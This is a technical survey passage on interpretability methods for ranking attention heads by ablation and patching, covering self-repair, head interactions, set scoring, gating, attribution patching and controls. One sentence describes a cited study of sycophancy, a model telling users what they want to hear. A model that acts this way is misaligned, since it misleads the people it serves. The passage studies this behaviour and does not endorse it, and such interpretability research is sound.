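The best-studied example of heads compensating for each other comes from GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 heads. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit margin between the correct and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

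This compensation by later components is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This surprised them because the models were trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70%, so the ablated component's contribution was reduced but still visible.

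In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They calculated how much a head's output directly raises the logit of the correct next token, then ablated the head to see how far the logit fell. If the direct contribution is 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model overcompensated, and the logit rose when the head was ablated. A head's PNS therefore depends partly on how often other components compensate for it on the chosen prompts.

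Some of this compensation involves no backup heads. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to the rescaling step before the logits, which divides the running sum by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the sum, so the division amplifies what remains. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task to two heads that normally lower the logit of the name that the name movers promote. Removing the name movers leaves these heads less to suppress, so they lower that logit by less.

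*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition already exists in the unmodified model, and that the seven IOI heads that fit its account are all counterweights. On that view, ablating a head also weakens the resistance to it, so "repair" is the wrong word. The dispute matters less for the ranking than for explaining the model, because under either account the drop after removing a head understates the head's contribution.

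### Measured interactions between heads

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the interaction $I$ in real models, with the rest of the model in the place of head B. They patched each head in both directions, replacing its activation in a normal run and copying its normal activation into a run on an altered prompt, and showed that

$$\text{effect of replacing} = \text{effect of copying in} + I$$

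For the OR pair this reads 0 = 1 − 1, and for the AND pair 1 = 0 + 1.

If interactions were negligible, the two kinds of patching would rank heads in the same order. On a subject–verb agreement task, the rank correlation was 0.996, where 1 means identical rankings. On one version of the IOI task, it was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction is limited by how much the altered prompt changes the head's activation, how much it changes the rest of the model, and how nonlinear the later computation is. In the agreement task, the two prompts differ by a single word, so activations change little. In the IOI task, the backup heads scored low when replaced because their interaction was negative, as in an OR pair. Heads that detect a repeated name scored close to zero when copied in because they depend on other heads also being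 active.

Other researchers have measured pairs and groups of heads directly. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports that, among all 45 pairs of ten IOI heads, some were mostly interchangeable and others mostly complementary. Three heads, two of them name movers, had almost no effect when ablated alone but contributed noticeably in pairs. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For one form of sycophancy, ablating the top ten heads together had 0.96 times the summed effect of ablating each alone. For two other forms, the ratio was between 1.27 and 1.48.

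There is also evidence that the effects of heads sometimes simply add up. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how intervening on pairs of heads in three layers of GPT-2 small affected gender bias. The joint effect differed from the sum of the single effects by less than 0.005, while the best single head scored about 0.1. However, the prompts differed only in "she" and "he", and Vaidvanathan and colleagues would expect small interactions in that case. On another dataset, the joint effects of pairs of whole MLP layers deviated far more from the sum.

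Chen and colleagues sorted the connections between components into AND, OR and additive groups by running both kinds of patching. A connection that matters only when replaced belongs to an AND group, one that matters only when copied in belongs to an OR group, and one that matters both ways is additive. They then cut one or two connections into the same component in GPT-2 small on the IOI task and measured how much effect on the output remained:

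| | Both kept | One cut | The other cut | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Additive | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The numbers match the truth tables closely, but partly because the sorting already relied on the effects of single changes. The components' functions provide more independent evidence. OR groups almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND groups usually joined heads with different functions. Additive groups contributed the most to the output, so heads probably do not combine mainly through pure OR and AND relations, at least in this model.

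### Causes that the outcome does not depend on

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard philosophical example of the OR case to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the shattering does not depend on either throw, but it would be odd to conclude that neither throw caused it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. David Lewis, who developed the theory that causation is a matter of what would have happened otherwise, accepted that such dependence is enough for causation but not required for it. PNS measures dependence, so a head with a PNS of 0 may still be a cause of an insult.

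Backup heads are a slightly different case, which philosophers call preemption. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later. Mueller writes that ablating one component at a time finds the head that produced the effect but misses the backup. If the backup compensated perfectly, this method would miss both heads, because removing either one alone would change nothing. Researchers can find the first head in practice because compensation is usually incomplete.

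How often this matters is an open question. In 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and thought that the effects of joint causes usually add up, so each cause can still be detected. Mueller argues that the problem can arise even though the quantities inside a network are continuous, because researchers impose a yes-or-no distinction when they set a threshold for which components count as causes. Counted PNS imposes one on every prompt, since it counts each continuation as either toxic or not.

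A PNS of 0 is right for an engineer who can remove only one head, because removing A alone would not stop the insult. But it is misleading if the engineer plans to remove thirty heads at once, because A and B both belong among the thirty and yet rank last.

### Scoring sets of heads

The usual response to overdetermination is to score sets of heads. The PNS of a set is the chance that the insult appears with the whole set intact and disappears with the whole set replaced. In the OR model, the set {A, B} has a PNS of 1, and we can call A a cause because it belongs to a set on which the insult depends. The set must also be as small as possible, because otherwise we could add any idle head to {A, B} and call that head a cause too.

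The scores of individual heads do not determine the score of a set. The single scores sum to 0 in the OR model and 2 in the AND model, but the pair scores 1 in both. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the effect of patching a set is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group in the set. These terms can be large enough that adding heads to a set reduces its effect. When they ablated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the logit margin fell by about 4.7, but it fell by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads.

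There are too many sets of heads to test them all. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, so testing every pair on 500 prompts would take about 262 million runs, compared with 512,000 for single heads. Yan and colleagues show that the number of sets grows as $N^S$ for $N$ heads and a fixed maximum size $S$, and exponentially if $S$ is a fixed share of $N$.

A greedy search builds one set by adding, at each step, whichever head most improves the set's score. Choosing 30 heads out of 1,024 this way requires evaluating about 30,000 sets on every prompt. It can still miss an OR pair, because neither head improves the score until the other is in the set. Yan and colleagues propose a faster method that allows each head to be partly replaced, adjusts the proportions by gradient descent, and pushes them toward 0 or 1. They compared it with a greedy search and with taking the heads that score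 highest individually. The score below is the shift in a gender-bias measure from intervening on 10% of the heads in GPT-2 medium, and the time is for each method's full run.

| Method | Score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single scores | 0.191 | 2.8 |
| Greedy search | 0.208 | 357 |
| Gradient descent | 0.203 | 1.6 |

The set searches gained less than 10% here, which fits the small interactions between pairs of heads on this kind of task. On Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model, single scores beat gradient descent at 10% of the heads (0.450 versus 0.366) but did far worse at 40% (0.366 versus 2.449).

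An engineer who already has a set of important heads can look for their backups more cheaply. Gong and colleagues remove the known set $S$ and measure how much the effect of ablating each other head $u$ grows:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid S \text{ intact})$$

Here $E$ is the size of the change in the model's output. For 1,024 heads this takes about 2,000 evaluations. On the IOI task, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by ablating each one alone. The result depended on which heads they removed, and the figure fell to 40%, below chance, when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every measurement made on one head at a time in the intact model, so a better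 single-head score would not solve the problem.

This method needs a starting set, and ranking heads by single ablations would miss both heads in a perfect OR pair. Copying activations into another prompt would find both, but it would miss AND pairs. Mueller therefore recommends ablating each head where it is active and activating it where it is not. Chen and colleagues estimate that using both kinds of patching at most doubles the computation a search needs.

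## Scores from ablating and patching heads

Researchers who rank heads by intervention usually run two tests on each head. They measure how much performance drops when they replace the head's activation, which they call necessity, and how much it recovers when they copy the activation into a contrasting prompt, which they call sufficiency. The tests are similar across papers, but the rules for combining the two results into one ranking vary a lot, and none of the rules described below gives the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS).

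### From pairs of prompts to a ranking

The engineer first needs pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied how models choose each step of a logic problem. For one kind of pair, they changed a single fact so that the model should pick a different premise, and kept the prompt's format and length the same. Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, used models that take both images and text. Each of their pairs was two images in which the same two objects swap places, with a question such as whether the dog is above or below the table. They kept only pairs for which the model answered correctly both times, since a model that answers "above" for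 both images is probably not using the images. They also used each pair twice and swapped the two images' roles, so that a head that favors one answer would gain no advantage.

The engineer then picks an outcome measure, usually the difference between the logits of two possible answers, and the token positions at which to replace the activation. The position affects which kind of head the method finds. When Nguyen and colleagues patched heads at the altered fact, they found heads that read the fact. Patching at the token just before the model's choice instead identified heads in later layers that help make that choice.

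Write $\Delta_1$ for the logit difference on the prompt that produces the behavior and $\Delta_0$ for the difference on the contrasting prompt. Let $\Delta_1^{-h}$ be the result on the first prompt when head $h$ takes its activation from the second, and $\Delta_0^{+h}$ the result of copying the other way. The normalised scores are

$$N_h = \frac{\Delta_1 - \Delta_1^{-h}}{\Delta_1 - \Delta_0}, \qquad S_h = \frac{\Delta_0^{+h} - \Delta_0}{\Delta_1 - \Delta_0}$$

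In the referee example, suppose the logit of "idiot" minus the logit of "official" is 4 after "complete" and −2 after "qualified", a gap of 6. Replacing the activation of head 7 in the "complete" prompt lowers the difference from 4 to 2.5, so the head's necessity score is 1.5/6 = 0.25. Copying its activation from the "complete" prompt into the "qualified" prompt raises the difference from −2 to 1, so its sufficiency score is 3/6 = 0.50. The scores differ because other heads compensate for part of the removal. Nguyen and colleagues instead report necessity as the share of the gap that remains after the replacement. By their formula, this head would score 0.75, and a lower score means a more necessary head.

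Dividing by the gap puts different prompts on one scale, but it also magnifies noise when the gap is small. A random change of 0.3 in the logit difference shifts the score by 0.05 if the gap is 6, and by 3 if the gap is 0.1. A few pairs with small gaps could dominate an average, so Nguyen and colleagues discard any pair with a gap below 0.5.

The engineer averages each score over the pairs, ranks the heads, and repeats the test on new prompts. The new prompts are needed because the highest of a thousand noisy scores are partly due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues ranked heads by sufficiency alone, then patched the top 30 together on a separate set of generated problems. Those 30 are about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Across their models, patching this proportion of heads restored nearly all of the gap when the model was choosing a premise or a rule, and roughly 60–85% when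 it was deciding whether to stop adding premises. The heads that read facts and rules contributed less as a group, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to several heads carrying the same information.

### Why the two averages do not make a PNS

PNS is how often a head is both necessary and sufficient on the same prompt, so adding or multiplying the head's average necessity and average sufficiency does not give PNS.

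Adding or multiplying Pearl's own PN and PS does not give PNS either. In the earlier table of 100 prompts, PN was 0.43, PS was 0.60 and the true PNS was 0.30. The sum of PN and PS is 1.03, which cannot be a probability, and their product is 0.26. Pearl's identity recovers PNS by multiplying PN by 0.35 and PS by 0.25, the shares of runs to which each applies, and adding the results. The product of PN and PS would equal PNS only if the outcome with the head intact were statistically independent of the outcome with it replaced, in which case PNS would be 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35.

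An average of logit differences also doesn't measure how many prompts change their answer. If the gap is again 6 and replacing one head lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1 on every prompt, the head's average necessity is 0.5, but its PNS is 0 because "idiot" stays ahead of "official" every time. If replacing another head lowers the difference from 4 to −2 on half of the prompts and does nothing on the rest, its average necessity and its PNS are both 0.5.

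The two tests also run on different prompts. Suppose that, among 100 prompt pairs, removing the head stops the insult in 50 and copying it creates the insult in 50. These could be the same 50 pairs or two separate halves, but any formula that uses only the averages gives both cases the same score. Even the share of pairs that pass both tests would not be the counted PNS, which keeps the prompt fixed and requires only the removal test. Copying tests whether the head's activation can produce the behavior on a different prompt.

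### Adding necessity and sufficiency

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, scored heads with a plain sum. They gave five models a short record with a website's domain name and IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet) and asked for one of the two. The models have between 128 and 1,152 candidate heads. Kadir and colleagues set each head's output to zero in turn, measured how far the log-probability of the answer's first token fell, and kept the 50 heads with the largest falls. They then patched each of these heads in both directions, using a contrasting prompt that had the same record but asked about the website's category.

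Ablating a head might hurt performance on any task, so they also required each head to be selective. Ablating it had to hurt retrieval more than it hurt, on average, three control tasks: naming the website's category, explaining what "IP" stands for, and doing a sum with no record in the prompt. Among the selective heads, they kept the 20 with the highest necessity plus sufficiency. Finally, they discarded heads on which a linear probe reacted to network vocabulary alone, which left one to nine heads per model.

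Ranking heads by the sum of their necessity and sufficiency scores is probably close to ranking them by sufficiency alone. When Kadir and colleagues patched the final heads together, necessity never exceeded 0.103 nats (units of natural logarithm), while sufficiency ranged from 0.05 to 10.79. The low necessity scores more likely come from how log-probabilities respond to changes in the logits than from the cause the paper suggests, which is that the log-probability of the right answer was already so close to zero that it had little room to fall. A log-probability can fall without limit. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.9999 on the retrieval prompt and 0.0001 on the control prompt, and that a head adds 3 to the answer's logit on both. Removing the head from the first prompt lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.002, while copying the head into the second raises the log-probability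 by 3.0. The sufficiency score is over a thousand times as large as the necessity score, even though the head contributes the same amount to the logit on both prompts. Measuring changes in logit differences instead of log-probabilities would avoid this mismatch.

Heads reach the patching stage only if ablating them alone does damage, so a head with a good backup drops out before anyone tests whether its activation can produce the answer. As a check, Kadir and colleagues ran a greedy search that added heads one at a time to a growing ablated set. The search started from the 30 heads with the largest single effects, so it could not bring back heads that scored near zero. Ablating the set it found did as much damage as ablating the 20 chosen heads, but the two sets shared only three to five heads. Kadir and colleagues take this as confirmation that the causal signal does not depend on the algorithm.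 However, which heads make the top 20 does depend heavily on the algorithm, so an engineer who wants to name the responsible heads would get two different lists.

In a small comparison, Kadir and colleagues ranked the individual numbers in the chosen heads' outputs first by ablating them, then by how much each recorded value revealed about the type of prompt. The two rankings agreed on the top number in only one of the five models. They also trained classifiers on the heads' activations, which recognised retrieval prompts with 99.5–100% accuracy. They then tested prompts asking for a new field in the record, the time in seconds for which other computers may store it. In Gemma-4-E4B the classifier recognised none of 200 such prompts, although copying the same heads' activations into a control prompt raised the log-probability of the right answer by 2.54 nats. The heads still carried the answer,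 but the classifier had learned a pattern that didn't cover the new prompts. All of these results come from one run per model.

### Scoring whole sets with both tests

Balanced utility causal selection (BUC) applies both tests to sets of heads instead of adding up scores for single heads. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) developed it in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, using Pythia-410M, a small research model with 384 heads. Each of their prompts contains 200 symbols, each a B or a C, followed by 50 copies of A. It also contains a request for either "various" or "successful", neither of which is a correct answer. The outcome is the logit of "various" minus the logit of "successful", and the count effect $\Delta$ is the change in this difference when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

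For a set of heads $H$, let $\Delta^{abl}$ be the count effect that remains after zeroing the heads' outputs at the final position. Let $\Gamma$ be the shift that results from replacing those outputs with their averages from the other count. The two scores and their combination are

$$\text{shrink} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta^{abl}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{match} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad Q = \lambda\,\text{shrink} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{match}$$

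Li and colleagues measure match in both directions, from 50 to 150 and back, and average the two. If $\Delta$ is 2 and ablation reduces it to 0.5, shrink is 0.75. If patching shifts the output by 2.4, match is 0.8, because the score falls when the shift is larger than $\Delta$ as well as when it is smaller.

The search tests each of 192 heads alone and keeps 48. From these, it greedily builds a set of up to 12, re-scoring the whole set with each candidate added. The results for four orderings of the symbols, with $\lambda = 1/2$, were as follows.

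| Order of symbols | Heads chosen | Effect removed (shrink) | Effect recovered (match) | Effect removed by random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 90.6% | 0.974 | 2.0% |
| Cs first | 12 | 65.5% | 0.759 | 4.3% |
| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% | 0.914 | 6.1% |
| Shuffled | about 7 | 86.6% | 0.823 | 6.9% |

The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen ones. Li and colleagues used separate batches of prompts for selection and evaluation, but only the shuffled ordering provides new prompts in the second batch. The other three orderings allow only one prompt for each count, so the second batch repeats the first. Their tests on pairs of counts not used in the selection are more informative, and there the same heads removed 61–84% of the effect. The heads did not transfer well between some orderings. Those chosen on shuffled symbols had a match of −0.91 when the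 Bs came first, worse than not patching at all.

Two engineers who ran the same interventions but chose different values for the weight $\lambda$ would act on noticeably different heads. When Li and colleagues selected for removal alone, the sets removed 89% of the effect on average and had a match of 0.645. When they selected for recovery alone, the sets removed 72.5% and had a match of 0.895. The removal-only sets had an average overlap of 0.58 with the balanced ones, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no heads in common.

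Li and colleagues also ranked heads without interventions, using only the calculation on recorded activations that produced the initial list of 192 heads. It multiplies each head's output by the direction that separates "various" from "successful" in the model's final matrix, and checks how much the product changes with the count. They kept as many of the top heads as BUC had chosen. Across the orderings, shrink plus match (maximum 2) ranged from 1.35 to 1.88, compared with 1.41 to 1.88 for BUC. Ranking heads by patching each one alone gave 1.29 to 1.87 and never did better than the calculation. The calculation suits this task well because the outcome is a logit difference and the heads act at the final position, where much of their output reaches the logits directly. A head that acts mainly through later layers could score near zero.

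Li and colleagues then tested the heads on ordinary language. They gave the model 16 short reports about an object, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. The model was right 77.2% of the time. Ablating eight heads chosen using only symbolic prompts with yes/no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets and 15.2 for eight heads chosen on the language task. The heads therefore also affect answers to prompts unlike those used to choose them. Li and colleagues say their results are consistent with the heads either weighing the reports or only helping to produce the words "yes" and "no".

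### A few necessary heads and no small sufficient set

Stöhr and colleagues first ranked the heads of three vision-language models by recovery, the sufficiency score $S_h$ defined above. They then ablated growing sets of top-ranked heads, replacing the heads with their average activations, to find the smallest set for which it and every larger set removed at least 90% of the logit difference between the two directions. To see whether the ranking mattered, they repeated this with heads in random order. The table gives the median over their datasets.

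| Model | Heads in the language part | Heads needed, by recovery | Heads needed, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 272 | 1 (0.4%) | 91 |
| Ministral3-3B | 832 | 7 (0.8%) | 208 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1,152 | 12 (1.0%) | 576 |

About 1% of the heads or fewer are therefore strongly necessary as a group, but they are not sufficient on their own. When Stöhr and colleagues kept only the top heads and ablated the others, none of the behavior survived at most set sizes. More than half of it survived only when they kept 71–100% of all heads, and random orderings did about as well.

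These findings are compatible because the top heads depend on the output of earlier heads, as in the "Nobel Peace" example. In Gemma, copying the best head's activation into the other run fully restored the original answer, but that activation already included the results of earlier layers' computation.

Single-head scores also failed to reveal the role of the image-processing stage. Almost no head in that part of each model had a recovery above 0.05. Yet copying the part's whole output gave a recovery of 0.98 to 1.0, so it evidently carries the information about direction. Stöhr and colleagues think the information is spread over many image positions and heads, so no single head carries enough to change the answer.

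They then steered the necessary heads. For a head with activation $h$, average activation $\mu$ and a direction $v$ that separates the two answers, they applied

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\langle h - \mu,\ v\rangle\, v$$

which amplifies whatever lean toward one answer the head already has. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points in InternVL, 6.5 in Ministral and 7.9 in Gemma. Steering equally many random heads did not reproduce the gains. But when they added a fixed vector to the same heads, as in Inference-Time Intervention, performance fell slightly in all three models. Finding heads on which the behavior depends was evidently not enough, since the result also depended on the steering rule. Stöhr and colleagues conclude that engineers should choose heads by causal relevance and not by decodability alone. Their experiments support this only in part, because they compared their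 heads with random ones and not with heads chosen by a probe.

### One gate per head

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, avoid testing heads or sets one at a time by scoring all heads in one optimisation. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the head alone and 0 ablates it. The model's own weights stay fixed. The method adjusts the gates by gradient descent so that the model assigns as much probability as possible to the correct text:

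$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term opens the gates of helpful heads and closes those of harmful ones. It doesn't move the gate of an irrelevant head, so a gate near 1 could mean that the head is essential or that it makes no difference. The second term resolves this ambiguity by pushing all the gates in one direction. It uses $\sigma^{-1}$, which increases with the gate and is clipped to keep the push weak. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates without this term, then continue from that point twice. A positive $\lambda$ pushes every gate toward 1 and produces $G^+$, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes every gate toward 0 and produces $G^-$.

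| Role of the head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

A head is facilitating if it stays on when pushed to switch off, interfering if it stays off when pushed to switch on, and irrelevant if it follows the push in either direction. Nam and colleagues checked these roles in four Llama 3 models by switching heads fully on and off. Ablating heads with high facilitation scores lowered the probability of the correct text, ablating interfering heads raised it, and ablating irrelevant heads had little effect.

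A head's role often changed with the random seed. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each model and task, changing only the seed. On questions about syntax, between 68% and 73% of heads counted as facilitating in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% did in all ten. Roles were more stable on mathematics, where 18–38% of heads were facilitating in every run.

The OR model from the previous section shows how this can happen. When the optimiser pushes gates toward 0, it can close either head without hurting performance, but not both. If it closes B, head A counts as facilitating and B as irrelevant. A slightly different starting point can reverse the labels. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. They recommend fitting the gates several times.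 To compare their scores with patching results on other tasks, they took each head's highest facilitation score over 10 or 20 runs. The heads that patching had identified scored higher than the rest.

A $G^-$ of 0.8 means that the best compromise between accuracy and sparsity over the whole dataset leaves the head at 80% strength. Gate values are not probabilities, so this does not mean that the head is necessary on 80% of prompts.

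A variant of the method separates heads that support different versions of one task. Nam and colleagues fitted gates on five word tasks to preserve a model's performance when the prompt contains worked examples and destroy it when the prompt contains an instruction. On a sixth task, turning singular nouns into plurals, the gates cut accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with an instruction. Gates fitted to do the reverse worked less well, cutting accuracy with an instruction from 98% to 21% when they should have preserved it. So the two abilities seem to rely on partly separate heads, to a degree that varies with the task.

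### The cost of intervening

Exact patching of $k$ components on $n$ prompts takes on the order of $nk$ forward passes, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). Qwen3-8B has the most candidate heads of the five models that Kadir and colleagues studied, and ablating all 1,152 on 200 prompts takes 230,400 runs. Patching every head in both directions would add 460,800 runs, but patching only the top 50 adds 20,000, which is why screening first is appealing. BUC evaluates about 700 sets of heads, 192 in the screening stage and up to 510 in the greedy search. If each evaluation runs 96 prompts once for ablation and once for patching, a single ordering of the symbols takes about 135,000 runs. Gating is much faster in practice. Nam and colleagues report fitting the gates in minutes, even for models with billions of parameters.

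The usual shortcut is attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every patch from a gradient. The gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the rate at which the outcome $M$ changes as one nudges the activation $a$. Multiplying it by the full change from $a$ to its replacement $\tilde a$ predicts the result of the patch:

$$\widehat{\Delta} = (\tilde a - a)\cdot \nabla_a M$$

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all components at once. For 500 pairs of prompts and 1,024 heads, this means 1,000 forward and 500 backward passes instead of 512,000 patched runs. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so this method needs about 250 times less compute.

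The estimate is accurate only if the outcome changes linearly between the two activations. Suppose the outcome is the probability of "idiot", which is 0.999, and the patch lowers its logit by 8 points relative to the alternative. The probability falls by 0.75, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.008, because near 0.999 the probability barely changes with the logit. An important head would therefore seem unimportant. *AtP* (2024) identifies two kinds of failure that hide important components like this. One occurs when a head's attention weights are saturated, meaning that nearly all of the weight is on one position, and it can be fixed by recomputing those weights exactly before using the gradient. The paper also proposes checking for missed components by patching random groups of the low-scoring ones to see whether the outcome changes.

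Other corrections use somewhat more computation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a quadratic term, which it finds to be the larger part, and a remainder, and computes the quadratic term with one additional operation on the gradient. In the example above, this would raise the predicted fall only to 0.04, because the curve bends too sharply for a quadratic to approximate. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) averages the gradient over ten points on the path from one activation to the other. In the same example, this predicts a fall of between 0.67 and 0.82, depending on which end of the path the points include. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses the attribution patching estimate for most components, patches a few exactly, and uses those results to correct the other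 estimates.

Plain attribution patching predicts the effect of patching a head without running the patch. It has a better basis than a probe, because the gradient comes from the model's own computation and is zero for a head that has no effect on the output. The prediction can still be badly wrong, so engineers who rank heads this way should run the actual patch on the top heads, and on a sample of the low-scoring ones, before acting on the ranking.

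### From an effect to a function

An intervention score measures how much the output changes when one replaces a head's activation with a specific alternative, at specific positions and on specific prompts. It does not show what the head computes. Nam and colleagues list this as a limitation of gating, and the yes/no ambiguity in the study of BUC is an example of it.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, show how much more evidence is needed to claim that a head has a particular function. They gave Llama3-70B sequences of arbitrary words that follow an ABA or ABB pattern and asked it to complete a new sequence. They believed that one group of heads turns words into abstract symbols (the "A" or "B" of the pattern), a second predicts the next symbol, and a third looks up the word that symbol stands for.

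Two kinds of prompt pairs helped Yang and colleagues identify what information each head carries. In one kind, the same word plays the role of A in one prompt and B in the other. If copying a head's activation from one prompt to the other changes the answer as though the role had changed, the head carries information about the role. In the other kind, the pattern stays the same and the words swap places, which identifies heads that carry the word itself. Yang and colleagues then ablated the top heads of each kind on 20 new prompts, and the probability of the correct answer dropped quickly to zero. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to ablate almost every head to get the same result.

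The ablation and patching scores established that the heads matter and, roughly, what information they carry. To test their account of how the heads work, Yang and colleagues examined where each head attends and found that the attention patterns matched it. For example, the heads that should detect a repeated word attend from the third word of an ABA example back to the first. They also compared the heads' outputs across prompts. Outputs of the first two groups were similar mainly when the words had the same role, while outputs of the third group were similar mainly when the words themselves were the same. The comparison also showed that the first two groups retain some information about the particular words, so their symbols are only approximately abstract, which the scores had not revealed.

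## Controls that test an intervention score

Replacing a head's activation can make insults rarer even if the head has little to do with insults. The head may matter for everything the model writes, or the replacement may push later layers into states that never occurred in training. The head may also score high by chance, which is more likely when a thousand heads are ranked.

The top-ranked head can get a high score by chance. Suppose all 1,024 heads in a model have the same true PNS of 0.05, because replacing any head changes the model's answer on a few borderline prompts. If an engineer measures each head on 100 prompts and the errors are independent, the highest score will usually be about 0.13. On new prompts, that head would score about 0.05. Significance tests can also mislead by chance, since at the usual 5% level they would flag about 50 of the 1,024 heads even if none had any effect.

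*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing any finding with the result of the same analysis on a randomised network. The paper collects false findings from AI research, where several methods, some of them causal, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of tests.

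### Does the ranking replicate, and is it specific?

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied several controls to a simple ranking of attention heads. GPT-2 small read four random words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell. The rankings from two separate sets of 100 examples were nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

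The five heads that ranked highest on the first half had an average effect of 0.412 nats on the second half. Huang compared them with 1,000 random draws of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats, and with 1,000 draws that took as many heads from each layer as the top five did, which averaged 0.051. No draw of either kind reached 0.412. Huang computed both controls from scores already measured for single heads, so they needed no extra runs, but they do not test the effect of ablating all five heads together.

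The ranking was not luck, but the five heads may not be specific to copying. Huang also ablated them on sums such as "7+5" and subtracted the effect on sums from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so ablating the same heads also worsened performance on sums by about 0.27 nats. For random sets of five heads, the middle 90% of differences ran from −0.130 to 0.163, a range that includes the top five's result (p = 0.078). A larger run, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the result, gave a difference of only 0.056 (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, whose output feeds all later layers, so ablating them would be expected to cause some general disruption. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the top five passed this test with a difference of 0.492.

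Arithmetic is a weak control here because GPT-2 small got none of the sums right. A task the model can do would show more clearly whether the ablation damages its other abilities.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran a broader test with six tasks and five models. For each task, they selected the attention heads and MLP blocks that scored highest on most examples, then zeroed them. For most tasks, this did more damage than zeroing a random set with the same mix of components. But zeroing another task's set did almost as much damage as zeroing the task's own. The gap was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy under one gradient-based scoring method and 5.4 under another. The two methods' sets for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while the first method's sets for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

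MLP blocks probably account for much of this. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks and three were heads. So the result is a reason for caution about ranking MLP blocks and heads together, but it is weaker evidence about heads alone.

Heads can also clearly pass a specificity test. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6%, but lowered general performance by only 1.0%. Zeroing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by about 6%.

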